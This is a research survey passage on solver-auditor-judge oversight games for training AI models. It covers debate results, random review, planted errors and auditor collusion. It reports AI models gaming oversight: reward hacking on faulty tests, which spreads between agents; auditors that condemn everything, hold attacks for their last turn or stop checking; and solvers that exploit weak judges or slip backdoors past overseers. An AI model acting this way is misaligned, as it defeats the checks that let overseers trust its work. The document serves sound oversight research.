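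| Task | Solver and auditor / judge | Judge sees answer only | Answer and auditor's assessment | Solver defends answer, no auditor | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
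| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues find that full debate helps in five of the eight cases, compared with the version in which the solver defends its answer unopposed. The solver and auditor game is closer to the two simpler versions, because the solver doesn't argue its case. Between those two versions, the auditor clearly helped in four cases and made a difference of about 0.02 or less in the others. In mathematics, the gpt-oss models gained from debate only because the solver's defence of its own answers had made the judge worse. The same happened with both Qwen pairs, so a principal may do better to withhold the solver's explanations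 from a weak judge.

Where the auditor helped in the original experiments, it mainly kept the judge from approving wrong answers. Compared with an unopposed solver, debate reduced the share of wrong answers the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. For training, approving fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because approving a wrong answer reinforces the error.

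Elasky and colleagues argue that an auditor helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the auditor's claims for itself. In the code experiments, the gpt-oss auditor was slightly worse than its judge at this and the smaller Qwen auditor was only 0.7 points better, so neither could help much.

The second condition showed up in the judges' written reasoning. In the three successful pairings from the first version, the judge worked through the problem itself in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues examined. With the gpt-oss models, this share dropped from 82% when the solver argued alone to 31% in a debate. With the smaller Qwen models, it dropped from 67% to 53%. These judges tended to summarise what the auditor had written instead of testing it.

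But even the successful judges may have checked less than this suggests. In the June update, the judge's recall (roughly the share of cases it got right) for the larger Qwen pair on code was 0.875 when the auditor was right and 0.466 when the auditor was wrong. Part of the drop could be because auditors make mistakes on harder problems. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from the judge simply adopting a better auditor's verdict.

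If that is right, the auditor in effect becomes the judge, and the arrangement is only as trustworthy as the auditor. That worked in these experiments because nothing rewarded the auditor for misleading anyone. A researcher who had worked on earlier debate studies made a similar criticism in a comment on the update, arguing that a design without adversaries is a more elaborate grader and doesn't test debate as a form of oversight. Elasky and colleagues agreed that the design isn't adversarial and said they wanted to train models under both cooperative and competitive rules.

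The same commenter worried that macro-F1 might favour debate merely because debate makes judges less inclined to approve. Elasky and colleagues checked this with a measure that gives zero to any judge that guesses at random, and all five improvements remained. The size of the improvement is less certain, since on code the larger Qwen pair gained 14 points with the original judge instructions and only 7.3 with simpler ones.

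### Why the experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by another team, in which the judge got worse in a very similar game. That team also trained a solver and an auditor on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the auditor learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. When the auditor spoke twice, it learned to agree at first and then attack the solution in its final turn, when the solver could no longer respond.

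The difference in models and tasks explains some of this. The other team's solver could already do most of its problems at the start, so the team restricted how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, which left both the solver and the auditor plenty to learn. An auditor that rarely sees a wrong solution can gain more by inventing errors than by finding real ones. The length limits on objections probably mattered too. The other team's auditor could write several hundred words, and Kenton and colleagues' auditor also dominated the judge before they limited it to 150 words or fewer.

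In the other experiment, the solver improved even as the judge's verdicts deteriorated. This is possible because training compares several solutions to the same problem, so the judge only has to be slightly more likely to approve a right solution than a wrong one. In terms of the noisy model, the difference between κ_tp and κ_fp can stay above zero even when both are high. Such a judge can still help train a solver, but it would be unreliable for deciding which answers are safe to use.

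Arcadia Alignment, a research organisation, found that training the auditor may be unnecessary. Instead of training the models, it used a substitute called best-of-N, which takes less compute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 objections to each solution and, in some versions, 20 replies to each objection, and a weaker judge scored the results. Choosing the highest-scoring solution from a random handful imitates training a solver to please the judge, and a larger handful imitates more training. The same method can select the auditor's most damaging objection.

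The 28 problems in the main test covered code, logic puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. On code, choosing solutions by the judge's verdict alone made them less accurate, so the judge could be exploited even without weeks of training. Adding an objection largely fixed this on code and proofs. But choosing the most damaging objection instead of a random one barely changed the solver's accuracy on any of the three kinds of task.

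By contrast, Kenton and colleagues report that in their preliminary experiments, an auditor that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than no auditor, and sometimes worse. The two findings are compatible because best-of-N only picks from what a model would already write, so the solver can't learn a trick that beats a fixed auditor on every problem. Learning such a trick is the main danger of leaving an auditor unchanged through a long training run. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit and says its data are too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a stronger auditor.

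Results also differ on whether the solver's replies help. Elasky and colleagues found that replies added almost nothing, and Kenton and colleagues found that they helped only with the weakened judge. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, replies improved accuracy on code and logic puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. A reply probably helps most when the auditor is misleading the judge and the solver can show it. Elasky and colleagues' auditor had no reason to mislead, so the solver had little to correct. This doesn't explain the result for proofs, where giving the solver more time to think helped more than any debate.

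### Human judges

Help from AI can make people worse at noticing a model's errors, so they may not be a safer choice of judge than a weak model. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters. The 3,957 questions included factual claims, deceptive behaviour by models, and plans that would be unsafe for an AI agent to carry out. Three raters answered each question, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

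Without help, the groups were right on 62.5% of questions, slightly below Claude Sonnet's 65.3%. But they were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. In another version, raters saw up to three answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong fell to 20.6%.

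A second kind of help, from Google's Gemini, had a similar effect. Gemini divided each question into smaller tasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Raters' overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Both kinds of help made raters more accurate on the questions that the models got right. The raters' answers had become more like the models' answers, which raised their overall accuracy but made them less useful for catching the models' errors.

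The noisy model gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose the raters were judging Sonnet's answers and every question had only two options. Without help, they would judge about 37% of its wrong answers and 24% of its right ones to be wrong. With Sonnet's suggestions, those rates would fall to about 21% and 16%. The difference between the two rates, which makes the penalty a deterrent, would fall from 13 points to about 4.

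The study has important limits as evidence about auditors. Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational, so the study can't show that the help caused the drop. The help was also more like a solver's than an auditor's, because it consisted of suggested answers from the same model whose errors the raters needed to catch. In Saunders and colleagues' earlier experiment, critiques that pointed out flaws helped people find more planted errors. Unlike a critique, which directs attention to a possible fault, a suggested answer gives the reader a reason to stop looking.

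Even so, offering people several options didn't make them choose carefully. On a test about lying models, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. They also cite earlier work in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found without its verdict. For the solver and auditor game, this suggests that a human judge should see the failing test or the disputed line before learning what the auditor concluded.

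Human judges are still worth including because they make different mistakes than models do. Human raters' errors had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. Someone who always knew whether to trust the raters or Sonnet would be right 78.0% of the time. But Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and pairings, and even the best rule for choosing between the two sources in each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better source alone. A principal therefore can't yet rely on software to decide when the human judge should overrule the model.

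### Does a trusted verdict assume away the problem?

A commenter on Hazan's companion post questioned its suggestion that incentives are a more fundamental problem than human values. The design assumes a process that can establish the right answer, and the commenter objected that many alignment methods already work well when developers have such a process.

Hazan replied that alignment is a more general problem than judging moral character, which he sees as a product of evolution and social pressure. He asked whether the commenter thought explicitly shaping a model's character was the only way forward.

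The commenter answered that developers can ignore character only if they have a reliable way to check answers. Without one, they have to think about how training carries over to unchecked work, which means thinking about character. The commenter added that starting from evolution and social pressure leaves out methods that examine or alter a model's internal workings.

Hazan's argument defends incentives as a way of producing good behaviour, but it doesn't solve the problem of a fallible judge. Social pressure also works poorly on misconduct that nobody can detect, and explaining where morality came from doesn't settle whether a proof or a research plan is sound.

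The noisy-verdict model is a better reply. It only requires a judge that rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. With a large enough penalty gap, even a weak judge can deter a solver from cutting corners. Kenton and colleagues' results support this, since their solver became more capable than its judge and still improved.

But the judge's error rates are fixed in the model, whereas training changed them in the experiments. The judge became less accurate as the unopposed solver learned to impersonate it, and giving the auditor too much freedom had a similar effect. An average error rate measured before training therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge will be accurate enough during training. The judge has to remain better than chance on the particular errors the solver learns to make, and it may be impossible to test this on the hardest work.

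Agarwal and colleagues concede much of this. They describe coding as an unusually clean test case because programs can be tested, call their experiments an initial testbed, and present the method as a complement to other safeguards, such as restricting what a model has permission to do. Their trained solver and auditor never faced a judge that could be persuaded. Kenton and colleagues used such a judge, but only on mathematics with definite answers. They expect models to find it substantially harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one on subjective questions.

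## Who checks the auditor?

An auditor can fail without raising any false alarms. It can stop looking for errors, as the Princeton auditor did under the default rewards. It can look carefully but miss the same kinds of errors the solver does. Or it can cooperate with the solver by staying silent about errors it has found. In each case the principal sees unflagged answers, as it would with a good auditor and a nearly perfect solver. To tell these situations apart, the principal needs evidence that doesn't depend on what the auditor flags.

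### Random review

Agarwal and colleagues propose getting this evidence by sending some unflagged answers to the judge, though they haven't tested the idea. Every flagged answer goes to the judge, and each unflagged answer goes with probability ρ (rho). The random draw happens after the answer and the decision whether to flag it are final, and its result stays hidden from both models, so neither can save its best work for the answers the judge will see.

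Each answer that reaches the judge falls into one of four cases.

| Auditor | Judge's verdict | What happened | Effect on rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the answer | Wrong | Correct catch | The auditor gains and the solver loses |
| Flags the answer | Right | False positive | The auditor loses |
| Stays silent | Wrong | Review exposes a miss | Both can lose |
| Stays silent | Right | Review confirms the answer | The solver gains, and the auditor may too |

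The important case is the exposed miss, where the judge finds an error the auditor didn't flag and the auditor loses reward. Every submitted answer has at least a ρ chance of reaching the judge, whatever the auditor does, so an auditor that never flags anything can't hide the solver's errors for long.

Most unflagged answers never reach the judge, so nobody knows whether they are right. Agarwal and colleagues warn against recording them as correct in training data or in estimates of the principal's value.

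Those estimates need a correction because the judge sees every flagged answer, and flagged answers are much more likely than others to be wrong. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 answers were wrong, and the auditor flagged 593, including 98 of the wrong ones. If ρ is 5%, the judge also sees about 470 of the 9,407 unflagged answers. About 9% of the answers it sees are wrong, although the true error rate is 1%.

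The remedy is to divide the value of each judged answer by its chance of reaching the judge:

estimated value = (1/*n*) × sum of (value of judged answer / chance of review),

where *n* is the number of submitted answers. The chance is 1 for a flagged answer and ρ for an unflagged one. With ρ at 5%, each unflagged answer in the sample therefore counts as 20. On average this gives the right result, at least according to the judge's verdicts.

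A small ρ makes the estimate noisy because it depends heavily on a few answers. Suppose an idle auditor flags nothing and 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong. If ρ is 25%, the judge finds about 25 errors and each counts as 4, so the estimate is usually within about 20 of the true number. If ρ is 1%, the judge finds one error on average and each counts as 100. There is a 37% chance that the judge finds none, and the principal would then conclude that the solver had made no mistakes.

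Noise of this size would make it even harder for a controller to choose between reward profiles. In the main Princeton run, the controller's final estimates of the eight profiles' values differed by less than 0.02. If the judge reviewed 5% of 1,600 unflagged answers, the estimated value would have a standard error of about 0.11. Even a full review could leave a standard error of 0.025.

### What review does to the incentives

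Agarwal and colleagues don't work out an equilibrium for random review, but a small extension of their minimal model shows roughly what to expect. In that model, the auditor decides how often to audit without reading the answers, and letting a wrong answer through makes no difference to its reward. Suppose instead that it loses *m* points on average for each wrong answer it lets through, where *m* is ρ times the penalty for an exposed miss. If *g* is the share of rounds in which the solver behaves well, auditing is worthwhile when

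(1 − *g*)(r_catch + *m*) > *g* r_fp + r_audit,

and the good-behaviour rate at the balance point becomes

(r_catch + *m* − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp + *m*).

With the earlier example rewards and no penalty for misses, the rate is 0.8/2, or 40%. Setting *m* to 1 raises the rate to 1.8/3, or 60%, and setting *m* to 9 raises it to 89%. An *m* of 1 requires a penalty of 4 points per exposed miss if ρ is 25%, or 20 points if ρ is 5%. Both penalties have the same average effect, but the rarer, heavier one gives the auditor less regular feedback to learn from.

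Review also affects the solver directly. If the auditor audits a share *a* of answers, a wrong answer reaches the judge with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)ρ. The solver should behave well when this probability is above Ω/(r_A − r_M), which is 25% in the example. If ρ is 10%, the auditor needs to audit only about 17% of answers to reach 25%. At the balance point it audits no more than that, so review replaces some of the auditor's work without exposing a larger share of errors. The benefit comes from the penalty for misses. With *m* at 1, the wrong answers that escape fall from 45% of all answers to 30% because the solver makes fewer errors.

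Once ρ exceeds 25%, review alone deters the solver from cutting corners, even if the auditor does nothing. The principal can lower this threshold by increasing the penalty gap. Raising the gap from 2 to 10 reduces the threshold to 5%.

This avoids the paradox of penalties, because the principal sets ρ and can keep it fixed even when errors become rare. A heavier penalty then has the lasting effect that Becker's theory predicts, though it may still make the solver abstain too often.

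Even if review can deter the solver by itself, the auditor is still useful for finding honest mistakes. Deterrence only stops the solver from cutting corners when it could have done better, and a review of 5% of answers would miss 95% of the honest mistakes.

In the coding game, a penalty for misses would also make an auditor more willing to risk an invalid test. In the earlier calculation, the auditor did better by staying silent if more than about 10% of tests were invalid. An average penalty of 1 point for silence about a wrong program would raise that limit to about 37%.

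However, the penalty must be in place before the auditor starts abstaining every time, because GRPO provides no training signal when every response in a group is an abstention.

### Partial audits in training

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) contains the closest test of random review. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, provides the reward. The paper studies a check that accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones.

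*The Solver and Auditor Game* first proves that the ordinary training record can't reveal when the auditor has accepted a wrong answer. Even if the record includes every task, answer and verdict, and every detail of how the model changed, it would look the same whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong, because correctness affects training only through the verdicts. Software that relies on this record alone therefore can't reliably detect the errors, and no correction based on it is guaranteed to reduce them without also making right answers less common.

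This also limits random review. If the judge that reviews unflagged answers has the same weakness as the check that provides the everyday rewards, more reviews won't expose it. The reviews need a better source of truth, such as an expert with more time or a more thorough set of tests.

Moya and colleagues then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The automatic check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which those two digits were correct but earlier ones were wrong, so copying it would pass the check but fail the task. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of right answers, copied hints and answers that the check would reject.

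Some runs also used audits that revealed whether an accepted answer was really right. Moya and colleagues used the results to adjust each training step:

change to the model = *g* − λ*Ph*.

Here *g* is the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest, and *h* is the direction that makes the audited errors more common. *P* removes the part of *h* that would alter the acceptance rate, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, so if the correction makes errors less common without altering the acceptance rate, it must make right answers more common.

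| Training | Accepted answers audited | Right answers on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% |
| GRPO with the correction | 25% | 95.2% |
| GRPO with the correction | 100% | 97.2% |

Without audits, the check accepted 99.4% of answers, so anyone who monitored only the reward would have thought training was going very well. Auditing a random quarter of accepted answers removed almost all of the problem.

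The result is encouraging for random review, which also relies on a random sample of answers that have passed a weaker check. But nearly everything about the task made partial audits easy. The model had one obvious way to cheat, so correcting it for a few copied hints would also discourage the rest. If a model had many unrelated ways to go wrong, we would learn little about the others from auditing one. The audits were also always right, and the experiment had no auditor that could become idle.

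### Planted errors

When the solver is good, random review finds few errors that the auditor missed, so the auditor rarely learns from them. The principal can instead plant errors for the auditor to find, much as airport inspectors send a fake weapon through the scanner to see whether the staff notice.

Economists have studied the same idea as a way to motivate monitors. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that gives a monitor a reason to check, even when checking takes effort and only the monitor knows what it saw. The principal occasionally has a worker secretly break the rules, and the monitor's pay depends on reporting it. The worker otherwise follows the rules, so compliance is nearly complete, and the few planted violations show whether the monitor is checking. Rahman calls this "virtual enforcement".

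TrueBit, a system for checking computations for blockchains, uses planted errors for a similar reason. Large computations are expensive to run on a blockchain, which is a shared ledger, so one participant does the computation elsewhere and submits the result. Others can earn money by finding mistakes in it. If mistakes are rare, checkers hardly ever earn anything and will stop checking. According to *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), TrueBit therefore forces the participant to submit a wrong result about once every thousand tasks. Checkers can't predict when this will happen, and they receive a jackpot for reporting it, so the reward for finding an ordinary mistake can be modest.

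The jackpot has to be large because planted errors are rare. If checking a task takes 1 unit of effort and one task in a thousand has a planted error, the jackpot must be worth at least 1,000 units. Any limit on the jackpot therefore limits the difficulty of the tasks that the system can reward people for checking.

The minimal model gives a similar result for the solver and auditor game. Suppose the solver always behaves well, but a share *f* of the answers that the auditor sees contain planted errors. If it earns *J* for each one it catches, auditing is worthwhile when

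*fJ* > (1 − *f*)r_fp + r_audit.

With the example rewards, *J* must exceed 23 if 5% of answers contain planted errors, and about 1,200 if only 0.1% do. An auditor that reads the answers, gains 23 points for a catch and loses about 1 for a false positive should flag any answer with more than about a 4% chance of containing a planted error. It would keep working, but most of its flags could be mistaken. Planting errors more often and offering smaller rewards would probably work better in training, where the principal can remove the planted errors before anyone uses the answers.

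Planted errors also make it easy to measure what share of errors an auditor misses. If the auditor flags 150 of 200 planted errors, the principal knows without consulting the judge that it catches about 75% of errors of that kind. The judge would have to review about 20,000 answers to collect 200 natural errors from a solver that is wrong 1% of the time.

This measurement covers only the kind of error that was planted. The bugs that contractors inserted to train CriticGPT were more severe than natural ones, and an auditor that earns most of its reward from planted errors may learn to find little else. Random review avoids this problem because it samples the solver's own errors. The two methods work well together because planted errors keep the auditor in practice and random review shows whether that practice carries over to natural errors.

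*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) suggests doing without planted errors and jackpots. Several participants would each have to submit their own result, so nobody could earn money by staying silent. A disagreement would start a formal dispute, but repeating the work multiplies the computation. The proposal also lets outsiders challenge a result, which is the only way a mistake shared by all the participants would come to light.

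### More than one auditor

A principal could also use several auditors and send an answer to the judge when at least *k* of them flag it. Suppose there are three auditors whose mistakes are independent, and each catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of right answers.

| Flags needed | Errors that reach the judge | Right answers that reach the judge |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 94% | 14% |
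| Two of three | 65% | 0.7% |
| All three | 22% | 0.01% |

Requiring one flag catches far more errors than a single auditor would, but produces nearly three times as many false alarms. Requiring two catches slightly more errors than a single auditor and cuts false alarms by about 85%. The choice depends on how valuable the judge's time is and how harmful a silent failure would be.

These gains can disappear if the auditors rely on one another. Suppose the principal penalizes them only when all three miss an error. If two of them each catch 60% of errors, the third auditor's check matters for only 16%, so it has much less reason to look. Agarwal and colleagues call this free-riding. They also warn of needless duplicate flags, and of cascades in which one mistaken flag influences the other auditors.

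Rewarding each auditor for its own flags, and hiding those flags from the others, would remove much of the incentive to free-ride. But it would also reward three auditors for finding the same obvious bug. Agarwal and colleagues suggest giving credit for informative complaints that help reach the right verdict, though they acknowledge that deciding which complaints are informative may be hard.

The larger problem is that the auditors' mistakes may not be independent. If all three auditors miss the same 40% of errors, they catch no more than one would, however well the principal designs the rewards.

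### Shared blind spots

Language models' mistakes overlap much more than chance would predict. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this overlap. Its basic form is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a solver and an auditor would each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions. The auditor would then fail on 55% of the questions that the solver gets wrong, compared with 10% if their mistakes were independent.

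The full measure also accounts for the models' confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. That distinction matters because an auditor that makes the same mistake as the solver will probably approve the solver's answer, while one that reaches a different wrong answer may still flag it.

Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. The bias remained after Goel and colleagues allowed for differences in accuracy, and it also affected models from other families.

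A comparison of 130 models found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. The models are now old and the questions were multiple-choice, so the finding may not apply to the errors that current models make in long pieces of work. If the trend has continued, though, buying an auditor from another company provides less protection than it seems to.

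An auditor unlike the solver may also be a better teacher. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones. The stronger models improved more when the two models had made different mistakes before training. This relationship was much weaker, but still present, after accounting for the difference in accuracy between the two. The judging and training results are correlations, so they don't prove that making two models less alike would improve either.

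The Princeton experiments are close to the worst case, since the solver and auditor started as copies of the same model. The smaller auditor in the additional run also came from the same family. Repeating the experiment with an auditor from an unrelated family would show how much the shared origin matters.

### Errors that suit both models

Two models can also settle on a shared mistake while working on a single problem. In many systems for solving hard mathematics problems, one copy of a model writes a proof, another grades it, and the first revises it in response. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a trap in this process, which it calls the "Cognitive Well". Each revision removes something the grader flagged, until the grader finds no faults in a proof that may still be completely wrong.

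Dang and colleagues give the example of an earlier system tested on 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. On 28 of them, it produced a proof that its own grader gave full marks five times in a row. A separate grader that had a reference solution judged most of these proofs completely wrong. They traced the problem to a loophole in the first grader's instructions, which suggests a form of reward hacking even though nobody was training the models.

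Asking the same grader five times therefore provided almost no protection against its errors. The repeated grades showed that the grader was consistent, not that it was right. A principal who used five copies of one auditor would face the same problem.

As a remedy, Dang and colleagues' system picks out a doubtful claim that the argument depends on and gives it to a fresh copy of the model as a separate problem, without the surrounding proof. It also asks for a proof of the opposite claim. If the opposite turns out to be true, the solver's approach has failed and it can try another. The grader gives the solver only a short list of mistakes, so the solver has less feedback to tailor its proof to.

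With Claude Opus 4.6, the whole system scored 85.7% on the 30 problems, compared with 23.8% for a single attempt. Much of that gain could come from making more attempts, so it doesn't measure the benefit of the fresh copies alone. But the result shows that a model can find errors in its own work when it sees the disputed claim without the argument that made the claim look plausible.

The Princeton auditor already has some of this protection because it sees only the task and the finished program. The danger would increase if the solver could revise its program until the auditor stopped objecting. A principal who wanted such revisions could have the solver work with one auditor and then send the final answer to another that hadn't seen the exchange.

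### Auditors weaker than the solver

Choosing a different model as the auditor often means choosing a weaker one, particularly if the solver is the strongest model available. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly oversight deteriorates as the gap in ability widens. They had models of varying ability play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. They measured ability with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven.

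In Debate, the overseer judges an argument between two models. In Mafia, a group of villagers tries to identify a hidden enemy. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects a program for harmful behaviour that its opponent may have hidden there. In Wargames, the overseer tries to contain an AI in a fictional story.

Engels and colleagues then calculated how well overseers might supervise a model 400 points above them in general ability. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each worked 72% of the time would both succeed only 52% of the time.

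| Game | Estimated chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Backdoor Code is the most relevant to the Princeton game. As models became more capable, they improved faster at writing backdoors than at detecting them, mainly because stronger models were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked. Among backdoors that worked, those written by stronger models were no more likely to get past the overseer.

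These percentages are rough guides at best. They come from old models playing assigned roles, and from curves fitted to a limited number of games. The opponent was also trying to defeat the overseer, while most solvers' errors are honest mistakes or shortcuts. The comparison between games is more informative. With the same gap in general ability, an overseer had about a one-in-two chance in one game and one in ten in another, so the design of the task can matter as much as the auditor's ability.

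This is another argument for flags that come with evidence. An auditor too weak to write a difficult program can still find an input that makes the program fail. A larger gap in ability between solver and auditor will cause more trouble on tasks where the auditor has to understand the whole answer before it can object to any part.

### When the solver and auditor cooperate

A capable, attentive auditor could still decide not to report what it finds. Economists have long studied this problem in organisations where a supervisor reports on a worker to an employer. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985, an early version of a paper published in 1986) argues that coalitions within such an organisation can greatly reduce supervision and the flow of information to the top.

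Suppose the auditor in the minimal model has found a wrong answer. Reporting it would lose the solver 2 points and earn the auditor 1. If the two could exchange rewards, the solver could offer the auditor 1.5 points to stay silent, and both would be better off. The principal could prevent this by raising the catch reward to at least 2, which is the reasoning behind Becker and Stigler's proposal to pay enforcers well.

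Random review makes a deal less attractive to both sides. If ρ is 25% and the penalty for an exposed miss is 4 points, the auditor's silence saves the solver only 1.5 points on average, because the judge may still find the error. By staying silent, the auditor gives up the 1 point for a catch and loses another 1 on average to the penalty. The solver would have to offer more than 2 points to save 1.5, so no deal could benefit them both.

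Heavier penalties for the solver have the opposite effect. Under the default coding profile, the two models' rewards add up to 0 after a correct catch and 0.1 when the auditor stays silent about the error, so together they gain only 0.1 from hiding it. Under the "strict_solver_catch" profile, they would gain 0.6. A principal worried about collusion should therefore raise the auditor's rewards along with the solver's penalties.

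Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish between a supervisor who misreports what it found and one who accepts payment to stop looking. They extend Tirole's model to cover both, and show that in some conditions the employer can ignore payments to stop looking. The distinction matters for an AI auditor because a principal who investigates it might find traces in its reasoning of errors it had found and not reported, but would find no such traces if the auditor had never looked.

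The comparison with people is limited because the solver in the Princeton training cannot reward the auditor. Each model's training depends only on its own reward in a single round, so the auditor gains nothing by protecting the solver. Collusion would have to come from something else, such as a shared reward, one model playing both roles, or a tendency to cooperate learned in earlier training. Wang and colleagues kept their coder and tester separate to avoid collusion.

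Random review works even if the principal doesn't know why the auditor is missing errors. The auditor may leave wrong answers unflagged because it is idle, shares the solver's blind spots or deliberately protects the solver. In each case, a judge that can recognise those errors will find the same share of them. The principal may still need to know the cause to fix the problem.

### When other models see the error

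A missed error does more harm if other models treat it as an example. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in teams of AI agents working on programming problems. Each problem had a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents had instructions not to cheat and could report the fault instead. They could also read a record of their teammates' programs, each labelled as accepted or rejected.

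Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the 17 experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Correcting the record afterwards reduced copying but didn't stop it. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then read the record still cheated. The record labeled the program as rejected, but the program still showed them how to pass the test.

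Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record. In networks of 256 agents, where one planted agent cheated in every round, cheating had spread to 30% of agents three rounds later, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

These agents weren't being trained, so the cheating spread through what they read rather than through rewards. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, but the difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. The problems made cheating unusually tempting, because an honest program was certain to fail.

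In the main Princeton training run, the solver doesn't see earlier answers or verdicts, so errors can't spread this way. They could spread if a principal used the game to supervise many agents that share a code repository. An auditor's silence would then do the most damage if the system displayed it as approval. Agarwal and colleagues' rule against recording unreviewed answers as correct would help, and Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Random review helps less here when the judge is slow, because other agents may copy an error before the review exposes the auditor's miss.
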